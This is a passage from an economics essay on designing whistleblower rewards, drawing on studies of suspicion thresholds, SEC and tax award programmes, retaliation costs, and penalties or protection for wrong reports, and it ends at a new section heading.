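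Even judges disagree about what such phrases mean. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 judges at training conferences, nearly all from state trial courts, to turn six legal standards into percentages. On average, the judges put "reasonable articulable suspicion", which allows the police to stop and frisk someone, at 42%. They put "probable cause", which allows an arrest or a search, at 50%, although the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* lists it among the standards that fall below 50%. The answers for suspicion had a standard deviation of 22.5 points, so answers of 20% and 65% would both be fairly typical. "Preponderance of the evidence", the civil standard, had a standard deviation of only 5.4 points, probably because it is defined as "more likely than not", which means above 50%.

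The most direct evidence on reporters comes from research on child abuse. Laws throughout the United States require professionals who work with children to report suspected abuse, and in most states the threshold is "suspicion" or something close to it. For *Reasonable suspicion*, Levi and Brown (2005) sent a survey to all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 replied. The survey asked them to imagine a child with an injury that abuse might have caused, and to suppose they had gathered all the information they could. They then marked, on a line from 0% to 100%, how likely abuse would have to be before they had a reasonable suspicion.

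For *What Does It Mean to Have Reasonable Suspicion of Child Abuse?* (2007), Levi put the same question to 637 people at training seminars, mostly social workers and teachers. Researchers later put it to 355 childcare providers for *How Childcare Providers Interpret ‘Reasonable Suspicion’ of Child Abuse* (2015). The two studies grouped the answers slightly differently, but the groupings are similar enough to compare.

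| Probability needed for "reasonable suspicion" | Paediatricians | Social workers, teachers and others | Childcare providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about a third | 35% | 31% | 12% |
| About a third to a half | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| Above that | 40% | 41% | 61% |

Expertise doesn't seem to bring agreement on a threshold. Levi and Whitehead (2008), in *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting*, surveyed 81 members of an honorary society for child abuse specialists, and their thresholds ranged from 10% to 100%. Thresholds may not depend much on country either. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, surveyed 1,581 paediatricians in Germany, where the law allows them to report but doesn't require it. The German thresholds were somewhat higher overall, but paediatricians differed more within each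 country than between the two. The comparison is rough because only about 9% of the German doctors contacted took part.

People's own answers about their threshold can also conflict. In the Pennsylvania survey, paediatricians also said how high abuse would have to rank on a list of possible explanations for the injury, and nearly half accepted fifth place or lower. But if only one explanation can be true, the fifth most likely can't have a probability above 20%, and anything above 50% has to be first. Many doctors who required a 50% to 60% probability also accepted fourth or fifth place. Levi and Brown found that 85% of the paediatricians gave inconsistent answers, as did 83% of the 1,233 professionals in *Mandated reporting thresholds for community professionals* (2012). Some of this may come from how people fill in unfamiliar scales, and they may answer differently about an imagined child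 than a real one. Still, it is hard to say that these people have a threshold at all, since it can move by thirty percentage points when the question is asked differently.

A phrase in the rules can therefore make well-chosen rewards less effective. Suppose that the authority with 1,000 suspicions sets its rewards perfectly for a 10% threshold, but tells people to report on "reasonable suspicion", and they read it as the Pennsylvania paediatricians did. At least 65% of them would not report a 15% suspicion, and 15% would not report even a 60% suspicion. The authority would lose at least $4.3 million of its $16.25 million.

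Some evidence suggests that the wording of a law affects what people report. In *Statutory threshold wording is associated with child maltreatment reporting*, Piersiak, Levi and Humphreys (2023) compared US states and territories from 2010 to 2017. Where the law used the word "suspicion" rather than "belief", the odds of a referral were 13% higher, and the odds that investigators substantiated a report were 8% lower. A lower threshold should produce both differences. As a rough illustration, suppose investigators substantiate 30 of every 100 reports they look into under a "belief" law. Under a "suspicion" law, they would then receive about 113 reports and substantiate 32. The extra 13 reports would contain about two substantiated cases, a rate of 15%, which is half the rate under the "belief" law. But states differ in many other ways, and Piersiak and colleagues don't claim that the wording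 caused the differences.

In Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, Levi favors giving reporters a ballpark probability, which he expects would bring "better agreement — not perfect, but better". This seems right, and it is very easy to try. A company could tell its staff that it wants to hear about anything with a one in ten chance of being fraud, and explain that this means most reports will turn out to be wrong.

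A numerical confidence threshold would not help with people who are already sure and still don't report. Berthold, Jud and colleagues (2021), in *Reasonable suspicion in reporting child maltreatment*, gave about 2,500 German doctors and therapists a written case, which for the paediatricians was an infant too young to crawl with a broken thigh bone. Among those who were certain that the child had been maltreated, 20% would not have reported it to child protection services. Paediatricians trained in child protection were much more likely to see grounds for suspicion, but the data did not show that they were more likely to report it. Fewer than one in twenty of those contacted answered, and Berthold and colleagues suspect that doctors in practice, who know the family, report less often than the survey suggests.

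## From a correct report to a payment

Some people who are certain of wrongdoing still don't report it, perhaps partly because they doubt that anyone will act on the report or pay for it. The thresholds calculated so far assume that every correct report earns the reward. In practice, a correct report can go unpaid because authorities drop the case, pay only above a minimum amount, credit someone else's tip or fail to collect the money.

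Let q be the *payment probability*, the chance that a correct report leads to a reward. A correct report is then worth qR on average instead of R, so

value of reporting = pqR − (1 − p)F − C

and setting this to zero gives

p* = (C + F) / (qR + F)

The formula assumes that an unpaid correct report costs the reporter only C, which means the authority never mistakes it for a false one. With no penalty, p* is C/(qR), so halving q raises the threshold as much as halving the reward. For the wheelchair clerk, whose cost is $10,000:

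| Payment probability | Clerk's threshold at a $100,000 reward | Reward needed for a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | $100,000 |
| 50% | 20% | $200,000 |
| 30% | 33% | $333,000 |
| 10% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 5% | never reports | $2,000,000 |

An authority that knows q can divide the reward by it at no extra cost on average. If q is 30%, it pays about $333,000 each for three in ten correct reports instead of $100,000 each for all ten. But the clerk acts on a belief about q and has no good way to find out its true value.

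The clerk gains V, the value they place on exposing a real fraud, if the authority acts on a correct report, even if it pays no reward. Action is also more likely than payment. Suppose V is $30,000 and the authority acts on 60% of correct reports. That adds $18,000 to the $30,000 that a $100,000 reward is worth at q = 30%, and lowers the clerk's threshold from 33% to 21%. A clerk who doubts that the authority will act expects less from both the reward and V, which may be why so many silent employees say that reporting wouldn't make a difference.

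### Where a correct report goes unpaid

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for a correct report only if the sanctions exceed $1 million and the person who reported volunteered original information that led to the case. The payment is 10% to 30% of the penalties collected.

The authority may never bring a case, even after opening a matter. According to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year ending September 2025 and closed 1,095 matters without one. It had never before published the number of matters it closed without action. The two figures don't give a success rate, because some of the closed matters must have concerned people who did nothing wrong.

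Even if there is a case, the sanction may be too small for the reporter to be paid. A sanction of $900,000 earns the reporter nothing, while one of $1.1 million would usually earn $330,000. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that it will pay the full 30% when that comes to no more than $5 million, unless the reporter took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system. The reporter therefore has to guess the size of a penalty years in advance.

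A correct report may go unpaid because someone else gets the credit, or nobody does. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the usual reasons for denying an award. Some people came forward only after investigators had asked them about the matter, and some passed on information that wasn't their own. Others sent tips that never reached the enforcement staff, or that the staff didn't use. For example, the staff may not use an engineer's accurate tip if it arrives a month after a colleague's.

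A correct report can also go unpaid because the agency collects no money from the wrongdoers. In fiscal 2025, one person helped SEC staff understand a set of complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and saved the staff significant time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had collected nothing.

Payment can also take years. Each SEC award comes after an investigation that can take years, and the money may not arrive in the year of the award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded a little over $60 million but paid out $170 million, so at least $110 million of the payments were for awards from earlier years. A reporter who wants 10% more for each year of waiting values $100,000 in five years at $62,000 today.

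These chances multiply. Suppose the authority wins a case on 60% of correct reports, 80% of those cases exceed the minimum, the reporter gets the credit in 75% of them, and the authority collects in 85% of those. Each chance is at least 60%, but together they make q about 31%, before allowing for the wait.

### 25,000 tips and 47 awards

The SEC publishes more about its programme than most authorities do, and its figures look discouraging. In fiscal 2024 it received about 24,980 tips (according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2024) and made awards to 47 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). In fiscal 2025 it received about 27,000 tips and made awards to 48 people. The award figures for fiscal 2026 come from a law firm's summary, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

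| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

Dividing 47 by 24,980 gives one award for every 530 tips, but this ratio is a very poor estimate of q. If it were q, the clerk would need a reward of about $53 million to report a 10% suspicion.

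The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Excluding their tips, there were 47 awards for fewer than 11,000 tips in 2024.

More importantly, q applies only to correct reports, and nobody knows how many of the tips were correct. If one in ten of those 11,000 was, 47 awards would put q at about 4%. If only one in a hundred was, q would be about 43%. For $100,000, the clerk would report a 50% suspicion if q were 43%, but would not report even a certainty if q were 4%. The awards and tips also come from different years, since an award made in 2024 usually rewards a tip sent much earlier.

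Counting award claims instead of tips gives a higher figure that is no more reliable. The SEC received 396 applications for awards in fiscal 2024, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and the 47 people given awards that year equal 12% of that. In fiscal 2025 it made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so 15% succeeded. But people apply only after a case has ended in sanctions above $1 million, so these percentages leave out every correct report that the SEC didn't pursue, or pursued for a smaller sum. They also include claims from people whose tips had nothing to do with the case. The SEC barred five people from the programme in fiscal 2025 for filing such claims repeatedly. Leaving out correct reports makes q look too high and including unrelated claims makes it look too low, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

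Short-term award results are also a poor guide to the full year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Over the full year, however, the SEC made awards to more people than in either of the previous two years.

Someone deciding now whether to report should probably pay more attention to the number of cases. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 456 the year before, which was 22% below 2024. Awards come from old cases, so a fall in cases may not reduce awards for several years. The SEC's chairman argues that the number of actions isn't the most informative measure of enforcement, and he may be right about deterrence. But the number matters a lot to a reporter whose reward depends on a case being filed, unless the SEC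 is dropping only the weak cases.

### Rewards for tax and for false claims

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has to pay informants 15% to 30% of what it recovers only when more than $2 million is in dispute. Givati describes a $38 million award for information about a big public company's taxes, which implies that the IRS recovered between $127 million and $254 million. A month earlier, it had paid a single informant, Bradley Birkenfeld, $104 million.

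Britain's tax authority, HMRC, announced a similar scheme in November 2025, more than a decade after the country's financial regulators had opposed rewards. It offers informants 15% to 30% of the tax collected, with no upper limit, when their information brings in at least £1.5 million. The smallest award would be £225,000, more than a quarter of the £852,483 that HMRC paid to all its informants in 2024–25.

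A weakness of the British scheme is that HMRC can refuse to pay even when a case meets every condition, whereas the American agencies have to pay. HMRC can also refuse if it already knew the information or could have found it through routine work, and an outsider can't check whether either is true. If informants think there is an even chance that HMRC will refuse to pay, a 30% share is worth no more to them than a guaranteed 15%.

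The False Claims Act has no minimum recovery. The reporter also files the lawsuit, so the government can't end the matter just by not acting. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the suit. If it does, the reporter receives 15% to 25% of what the suit recovers. If it declines, the reporter can continue alone and receive 25% to 30%.

The reporter's larger share when the department declines a suit does not make up for losing the government's help. Suppose the department takes over a quarter of well-founded suits and wins 90% of them, while reporters' own lawyers win 10% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, but most of the money recovered under the act has come from suits that the department joined. If a successful suit would recover $1 million, the reporter's average payment is $180,000 with the department's help, at a 20% share, and $27,500 without it,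 at 27.5%. Before the department decides whether to join, the chance that a well-founded suit leads to a payment, q, is 30%.

### What reporting costs people

All of these calculations require a figure for C, and good data are scarce because people who report quietly don't appear in public records. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly selected 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 1.5 to 3 hours researching each. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries.

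Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers. The low end of each range counts every unclear case as a "no", and the high end counts them all as a "yes". Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, made little difference to 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

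With only 30 cases, even a random sample in which half suffered career harm would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about a third to two thirds. This sample isn't random, because it includes only well-known cases in which the tip succeeded. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, this probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity. Famous cases may also involve more retaliation, because a sacking makes a whistleblower's story more newsworthy. But the sample leaves out people who stayed silent because they expected severe retaliation, and they would have suffered more if they had reported.

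Another limitation is that at least 90% of these whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Nearly all of them were sure, and they were right. The sample therefore shows what people lose by making a correct report, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens to someone who reports a 10% suspicion and turns out to be wrong.

### An engineer with a 25% suspicion

An engineer at a battery manufacturer notices that the safety-test results for several batches are identical to the last decimal place. The company has told investors that it tests every batch. Someone may have copied the results, or the software may have exported the same file several times. The engineer puts the chance of fraud at 25%.

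Reporting to the SEC would take $30,000 in legal fees and time. The engineer also sees a 50% chance, the middle of Beri and Baker's range for career harm, of ending up in a worse job at a cost of $300,000 over the years. The expected loss is $180,000. If the authority wants reports from 25% confidence, there is no penalty for being wrong, and q is 30%, the reward has to be

R = 180,000 / (0.25 × 0.30) = $2.4 million

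which is 20% of a $12 million sanction. If every correct report earned the reward, $720,000 would be enough.

The SEC's presumption would give a blameless engineer the full 30%, or $3.6 million, and the threshold would fall to about 17%. The threshold would be 25% with an $8 million sanction and 100% with a $2 million sanction, at which point even an engineer who was certain would only break even. The SEC's $1 million minimum therefore matters less to this engineer than it seems to, because reporting wouldn't be worth the risk for sanctions a little above it anyway.

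Using either end of the career-harm range instead of the middle changes the required reward only modestly, to $2.1 million or $2.7 million. It matters much more whether the harm depends on the report being correct. The $2.4 million figure assumes that the engineer's career suffers equally whether or not there was a fraud. If the company retaliates only when the report is correct, the $150,000 of expected career damage arises only when a reward is also possible, and the engineer bears just $30,000 of costs either way. A reward of $900,000 is then enough for a 25% threshold. The true figure is probably in between, since managers with nothing to hide may still resent an accusation, but we can't tell from Beri and Baker's sample.

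The engineer could also wait. Suppose it will become clear in a few months whether the results were copied, but waiting halves q to 15% because a colleague may report first. With a $2.4 million reward, reporting now is worth nothing on average, because the engineer is exactly at the threshold. Waiting is worth $45,000 on average, because the engineer then bears the $180,000 cost only if there was a fraud. Anyone near the threshold has a strong reason to wait, and meanwhile the company goes on selling batteries it may not have tested.

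Authorities try to discourage this. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, but even halving the award wouldn't make this engineer report at once, because it has the same effect as halving q. HMRC goes further and tells informants not to try to find out more before they report. That protects investigations, and perhaps the informants, but it means people are expected to report with whatever confidence they already have.

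### Reporters who dislike gambles

The engineer has so far been risk-neutral, but few people are when a large part of their wealth is at stake. Economists often describe a cautious person as someone who maximises average *utility*, a measure of how good an outcome is for them, which rises more slowly as they get richer. If utility is, for example, the square root of wealth, going from 100 to 121 raises it from 10 to 11, and going from 100 to 81 lowers it from 10 to 9. This person would therefore refuse a bet with equal chances of winning 20 and losing 19.

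Suppose someone with wealth of 100 can report a suspicion at a cost of 19 and is 25% confident, and that a correct report always earns the reward. Silence leaves them with a utility of 10. Reporting leaves them with 81 if they are wrong, a utility of 9, and 81 + R if they are right. They break even when

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × √(81 + R) = 10

The square root has to be 13, so 81 + R is 169 and the reward R is 88. A risk-neutral person would need 19/0.25, or 76. Risk aversion raises the required reward by only about 16%.

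It adds much more when payment is uncertain, because the chance of receiving the reward becomes small. The table assumes the same person and the same 25% confidence.

| Payment probability | Reward needed, risk-neutral | Reward needed, cautious | Average paid per correct report to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | 88 | 88 |
| 60% | 127 | 164 | 99 |
| 30% | 253 | 418 | 125 |

At q = 30%, the cautious reporter needs a reward 65% larger than the risk-neutral one does. If the engineer's $180,000 is 19% of everything they have, including future earnings, the required reward rises from $2.4 million to nearly $4 million. That is 33% of a $12 million sanction, more than the SEC may pay.

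As the last column shows, a low q costs the authority nothing extra when reporters are risk-neutral, because it pays a larger reward less often. With cautious reporters, raising q from 30% to 60% cuts the average payment per correct report by about a fifth. Paying smaller awards more reliably, for example by removing the $1 million minimum, would therefore get the same reports for less money, although the authority would have to process more claims.

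Lottery sales show that some people like long shots, and a reporter hoping for a $100 million award may overrate a tiny chance of getting one. This seems unlikely to be true of many engineers who have mortgages to pay.

### Whether rewards bring in reports

The best field evidence is still the finding by Dyck and colleagues that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies, than elsewhere. The growth in tips to the SEC, from 18,354 in fiscal 2023 to 24,980 in fiscal 2024, is much weaker evidence because two people sent more than half of the 2024 tips.

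Whistleblowers rarely put money first. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases and a financial one in 27%. Money could have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 had reported through a channel that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of what people do when a reward is on offer. The study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers is better evidence, because they had all filed suits that could earn them a share of the recovery. Their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

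People may say this partly because it sounds better, but it could also be true of someone who would have stayed silent without the reward. Suppose the clerk is 25% confident and reporting costs $10,000. If the fraud is real, reporting has an expected moral value to the clerk of $18,000 and an expected reward of $30,000. At 25% confidence, the moral value is worth $4,500 and the reward $7,500. Neither covers the cost, but together they are worth $12,000, so the clerk reports. The clerk could then honestly say that the point was to stop the fraud. This assumes that the payment doesn't weaken the moral motive, though some experiments suggest it can.

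### Paying to deter

Givati's model asks how an authority can deter violations with the smallest possible reward, which is a different question from the one about thresholds. He concludes that the reward should rise with the violator's gain relative to the sanction, with the reporter's personal cost, and with the chance that a true report fails. The wheelchair firm example illustrates the reasons for this.

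Suppose the firm would gain $1 million from a fraud and the sanction is $5 million. The firm is better off honest if its chance of paying the sanction is above 20%. One of four people, each equally likely, will see the fraud and be certain of it: the temp, whose cost of reporting is $1,000, the clerk ($10,000), the sales manager ($60,000) or the finance director ($150,000). A reward just over $1,000 is enough to deter the fraud, because the temp would report it if they saw it, and the firm's chance of paying would be 25%.

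If the sanction is only $2.5 million, the chance of being caught has to be above 40%. The clerk then has to be willing to report too, which requires a reward of more than $10,000. Givati's most surprising result is that a less serious violation can need a larger reward, because the law usually punishes it less and deterring it therefore takes a higher chance of being caught.

Now suppose half of all true reports fail. With the $5 million sanction, relying on the temp alone gives only a 12.5% chance of a fine. The authority also needs the clerk, who would be paid only half the time, so the reward has to exceed $20,000. The required reward rises from $1,000 to more than $20,000 because the failures both weaken deterrence and make people less willing to report.

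Givati also finds that the reward should rise when *false* reports are more likely to succeed. An honest firm then runs some risk of a fine, so breaking the law adds less to its risk. If the honest firm's risk is 10%, the fraud in the last example raises it by only 15 points, to 25%, which is no longer enough to deter the firm. A higher reward makes both true and false reports more attractive, but Givati argues that it increases true reports by more. Beri and Baker use the same reasoning when they say that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many false reports people send.

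This advice works badly for an authority that wants reports only above a certain confidence. Suppose the authority has offered the clerk $333,000, the right reward for a 10% threshold when q is 30%, and that a wrong report has a 3% chance of earning the reward by mistake. That chance alone is worth about $10,000, which covers the clerk's whole cost. Reporting then pays at any confidence, even zero, and a higher reward makes the problem worse.

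## Penalties and deposits for wrong reports

A modest penalty would stop the clerk from reporting without evidence in the hope of being paid $333,000 by mistake. If a failed report costs the clerk $5,000, reporting without evidence loses about $4,850 on average. But most people who send a wrong report probably believed it, and they would have to pay the penalty too.

### A firm, an employee and a court

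Buccirossi and colleagues show how a penalty can separate true reports from false ones. In their model, a firm decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what the firm did and either files a case or stays silent. The court sometimes acquits a guilty firm or convicts an innocent one, but makes each error less than half the time. The employee collects a reward R if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty F if it doesn't.

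Suppose the court convicts 80% of guilty firms and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of winning a true case are then 80 to 20, or 4, and the odds of winning a false one are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Filing pays on average when the odds of winning are greater than F/R. With a reward of $100,000, the result depends on the penalty like this:

| Penalty | F/R | Average gain from a true case | Average gain from a false case | Who files |
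|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.05 | $79,000 | $5,500 | Everyone |
| $100,000 | 1 | $60,000 | −$80,000 | Only employees of guilty firms |
| $500,000 | 5 | −$20,000 | −$440,000 | Nobody |

The middle result holds for any penalty between about $11,000 and $400,000.

The firm takes this into account. Suppose the fine is $5 million. If only true cases reach the court, a guilty firm pays $4 million on average and an honest firm pays nothing, so breaking the law is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $4 million. If everyone files, a guilty firm still pays $4 million on average but an honest firm pays $500,000, so breaking the law is worthwhile if it brings in more than $3.5 million. If nobody files, breaking the law is always worthwhile, because the model has no other way for fraud to be discovered. A penalty for wrong reports that is too heavy therefore does more damage here than one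 that is too light, although the model leaves out the cost of putting innocent firms on trial.

Setting the penalty equal to the reward gives the middle result whenever the court errs less than half the time in each direction. The ratio F/R is 1, and such a court gives a true case better than even odds and a false case worse than even odds. The authority doesn't need to know the court's exact error rates.

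Retaliation removes this convenience, because the reward then has to exceed the harm from retaliation by an amount that depends on the court. The table assumes that retaliation costs the employee $20,000 and that the penalty is also $20,000.

| Guilty firms convicted | Innocent firms convicted | True cases pay above | False cases pay above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | $22,100 | $1,980,000 |
| 80% | 10% | $30,000 | $380,000 |
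| 55% | 45% | $52,700 | $68,900 |

With the worst court, the authority has to choose a reward within a range about $16,000 wide, and a reward in that range works only if everyone has the same cost. A colleague who would lose $40,000 to retaliation needs a reward of about $89,000 to file a true case, but at that level the first employee gains by filing false ones. Because no single reward suits both employees, Buccirossi and colleagues advise against reward programmes in countries with unreliable courts.

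Demanding stronger evidence doesn't make a court more accurate. Suppose a stricter court convicts 60% of guilty firms and 3% of innocent ones. The reward is $100,000 and the penalty is $200,000. Ignoring retaliation, an employee with a true case could expect to gain $40,000 by reporting under the old standard, but would now expect to lose $20,000 and so has a reason to stay silent. A court might become stricter without anyone planning it, because judges and juries distrust paid witnesses. Buccirossi and colleagues think fear of this distrust is one reason antitrust officials at the US Justice Department opposed rewards for reporting cartels.

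### What penalties do to people who are unsure

Unlike the employee in the model, the wheelchair clerk doesn't know whether the firm is guilty. A penalty of $100,000 to match the $100,000 reward would raise the clerk's break-even confidence from 10% to 55%. The authority could bring it back to 10% by raising the reward to $1 million. But if the court convicts 10% of innocent firms, a completely baseless case would have the same 10% chance of winning as the clerk's honest suspicion, so no combination of reward and penalty could encourage one and deter the other.

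Penalties are also limited by what the reporter can pay. A temp with $3,000 in the bank can't pay a $100,000 penalty, so the threat of one has little effect. This limit matters most when the reward is a share of a large recovery. If a false report has a 10% chance of earning $2.4 million, the penalty when it fails has to be about $267,000 to make it unprofitable. If courts convicted only 1% of innocent firms, a penalty of about $24,000 would be enough, and many employees could pay that. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programmes with large rewards need criminal penalties for fabricated claims. Prison can deter people who couldn't pay a fine, but it presumably also frightens honest reporters more than a fine does.

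An authority can reduce the harm to honest people by punishing only people convicted of fabricating reports. In an extended version of the model, if the firm is acquitted, the employee is tried for inventing the evidence. Suppose this second trial convicts 60% of fabricators and 5% of honest reporters, and the penalty is $200,000. The average penalty for a failed case is then $120,000 for a fabricator and $10,000 for an honest reporter, and the clerk's confidence threshold is 18%. If the authority instead charged everyone $120,000 for a failed case, the threshold would be 59%.

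Even a small risk of a wrongful conviction nearly doubles the clerk's threshold, but punishing every mistake would be far worse. The second court has to decide what the clerk believed, which is difficult. If it convicted 30% of honest reporters, the average penalty would be $60,000 and the threshold would be 44%.

The United States mostly relies on the threat of perjury charges. Reports to the SEC carry this threat, and Buccirossi and colleagues believe it helps to explain why several US programmes haven't had a major problem with fabricated claims. They also quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thought that perjury law and the need for a successful case were enough to prevent outright invention, but that a large bounty could lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious". The threat of perjury charges can't discourage this, because these people aren't lying. They have become more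 confident in their suspicions, perhaps without noticing, and a penalty for every wrong report would at least give them a reason to check.

### Protection for those who believe, or for those who are right

Laws that protect reporters from dismissal involve the same choice. They can protect anyone who reports with a reasonable belief, as US and British law does, or only people whose reports prove correct. In Germany, courts refused to reinstate Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse who had correctly reported her employer, and she won only at the European Court of Human Rights. International bodies such as the G20 and the OECD favour making protection easy to get for anyone who reports in good faith.

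In *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested whether easy protection attracts false reports. In a Hamburg laboratory, 600 people, nearly all students, each played 30 rounds in groups of four. In each round, the employer could earn 50 extra points by harming a bystander. The employee then decided whether to report the employer to a prosecutor, who could pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose the round's wage.

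Half the employees were unproductive, and the employer earned more by replacing them, which gave them a reason to send false reports if doing so would save their jobs. Nobody received a reward for reporting. The table gives the share of employees who reported when the employer had misbehaved and when it hadn't, and the share of reports that prosecutors investigated.

| Who gets protection | Unproductive: true reports | Unproductive: false reports | Productive: true reports | Productive: false reports | Reports investigated |
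|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% | 23% | 64% | 14% | 93% |
| Anyone who reports | 97% | 81% | 89% | 38% | 65% |
| Reporters whose report leads to an investigation | 90% | 72% | 81% | 27% | 79% |
| Reporters whose report proves correct | 92% | 19% | 80% | 5% | 79% |

Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports but many more false ones. The share of reports that pointed to real misbehaviour fell from 71% to 58%, so prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Employers with unproductive employees misbehaved about as often as they did without any protection (39% against 38%). Some of the false reports came from productive employees, whom employers had no reason to dismiss. Ten of the 44 who faced an honest employer always reported it anyway. They were more averse to risk than those who never did, which suggests that they reported as a form of insurance.

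Protecting only correct reporters kept nearly all the extra true reports and removed most of the false ones. Prosecutors made the wrong decision in 23% of cases, compared with 41% when everyone who reported was protected. Employers with unproductive employees misbehaved 20% of the time, which was significantly less than under the easy rule but not significantly different from having no protection. Employers with productive employees misbehaved just as often as before. In a further version where investigations missed 30% of real misbehaviour, people didn't send significantly fewer true reports, although misbehaviour seemed to rise.

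Every employee in this experiment knew the truth, so every false report was a lie. The results are good evidence about fabrication, but not about people who are unsure, like the clerk. For them, protection that depends on being right acts as a penalty for being wrong. Suppose the clerk's $10,000 cost is $1,000 in time and legal fees and $9,000 from retaliation, and that protection prevents all retaliation. At a reward of $100,000, protecting only correct reporters lowers the clerk's threshold from 10% to 9.2%. For the sales manager, who stands to lose $59,000 to retaliation, it lowers the threshold from 60% to 38%. Protecting everyone who reports would lower both thresholds to 1%.

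Buccirossi and colleagues also object that the experiment settles the question of guilt at once, while a real case can take years, during which the firm can retaliate against an employee whose protection hasn't started yet. They add that the employees in the experiment faced no penalty for lying, and expect that a penalty would change the results, which seems right. Protecting everyone who reports and prosecuting the liars would suit the clerk better, if courts can identify liars reliably. The US Labor Department, for example, can't impose penalties for false claims in the protection cases it handles, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. It dismissed half of the cases it completed in 2016, but a dismissal doesn't show whether the employee lied.

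### Lawsuits as a filter

An authority can penalize people after their reports fail, and it can also make them commit money before it looks at a report. The False Claims Act imposes this kind of upfront expense, perhaps unintentionally, by requiring anyone who wants a reward to file a lawsuit. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that this expense is one of the law's most valuable features.

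Their example has 1,000 government contractors, of whom 100 can gain $6 million each by cheating. The fine is $20 million, and the government can afford to investigate 50 firms. If it picks them at random, a cheat has a 5% chance of being caught and expects to pay $1 million, so all 100 cheat. Tips deter cheating only if they are accurate enough. With 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones that look the same, the chance rises to 20% and the expected fine to $4 million, which is still less than the $6 million gain.

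Some employees have strong evidence, which is always right, and others have heard a rumour, which is right 10% of the time. Reporting costs either of them $250,000. A reward of 10% of the fine is worth $2 million to an employee with strong evidence and an average of $200,000 to one with a rumour, so only employees with strong evidence report. If half the cheating firms have such an employee, the government gets 50 good tips and investigates all of them. A firm would then expect to pay $10 million if it cheated, so it stays honest. If the government raises the reward to 25% of the fine, a rumour is worth $500,000 on average, everyone reports, and fraud increases because cheating becomes profitable again.

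Making reporting cheaper can also bring in more rumours. If reporting costs nothing, every rumour is worth reporting, however small the reward, and Casey and Niblett worry that the SEC's anonymous tips come close to this. A cost that falls only on people whose reports fail works better than one that everyone pays. If a failed report costs an extra $500,000, people with rumours don't report until the reward reaches 35% of the fine, instead of 12.5%. People with strong evidence aren't affected, because in this example their reports never fail.

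Everyone who files a False Claims Act suit pays to prepare a complaint that will survive in court. People with weak cases can expect to pay more, because a judge may order the loser to pay some of the other side's costs and the government takes over the expense only of suits it joins. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings also turn down cases they expect to lose. Up to September 2009, the government's side won or settled 95% of the 1,134 suits that the Justice Department had joined and 6% of the 3,920 that it hadn't. Casey and Niblett take this as a sign that the department judges cases well. They acknowledge that it may also just be good at winning them, in which case some of the 94% that failed without it may have been true.

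The argument depends on people knowing how strong their evidence is. A clerk who has seen some odd invoices may have found a real fraud without knowing it, and finding out through a lawsuit is very expensive. Casey and Niblett also concede that a cautious person may refuse to gamble on a lawsuit even with strong evidence, and that a cost affects people differently depending on their motives. Someone who reports out of conscience may have good information but no money, so a cost may deter a useful report. Someone who wants revenge may be happy to pay to see a former employer investigated even if it did nothing wrong.

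When reports are simple and the stakes are small, the case for a filter depends on how much the reports cost to check. An Australian line for anonymous tips about benefit fraud offered no rewards and took about 2,115 calls a week in 2010. The government reviewed 43,000 cases and reduced 7,954 payments, a success rate of 18%. This saved about $2.3 million, or $53 per case reviewed. Unless the tip line also deterred a lot of fraud, the reviews probably cost more than they saved.

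### Fees and deposits

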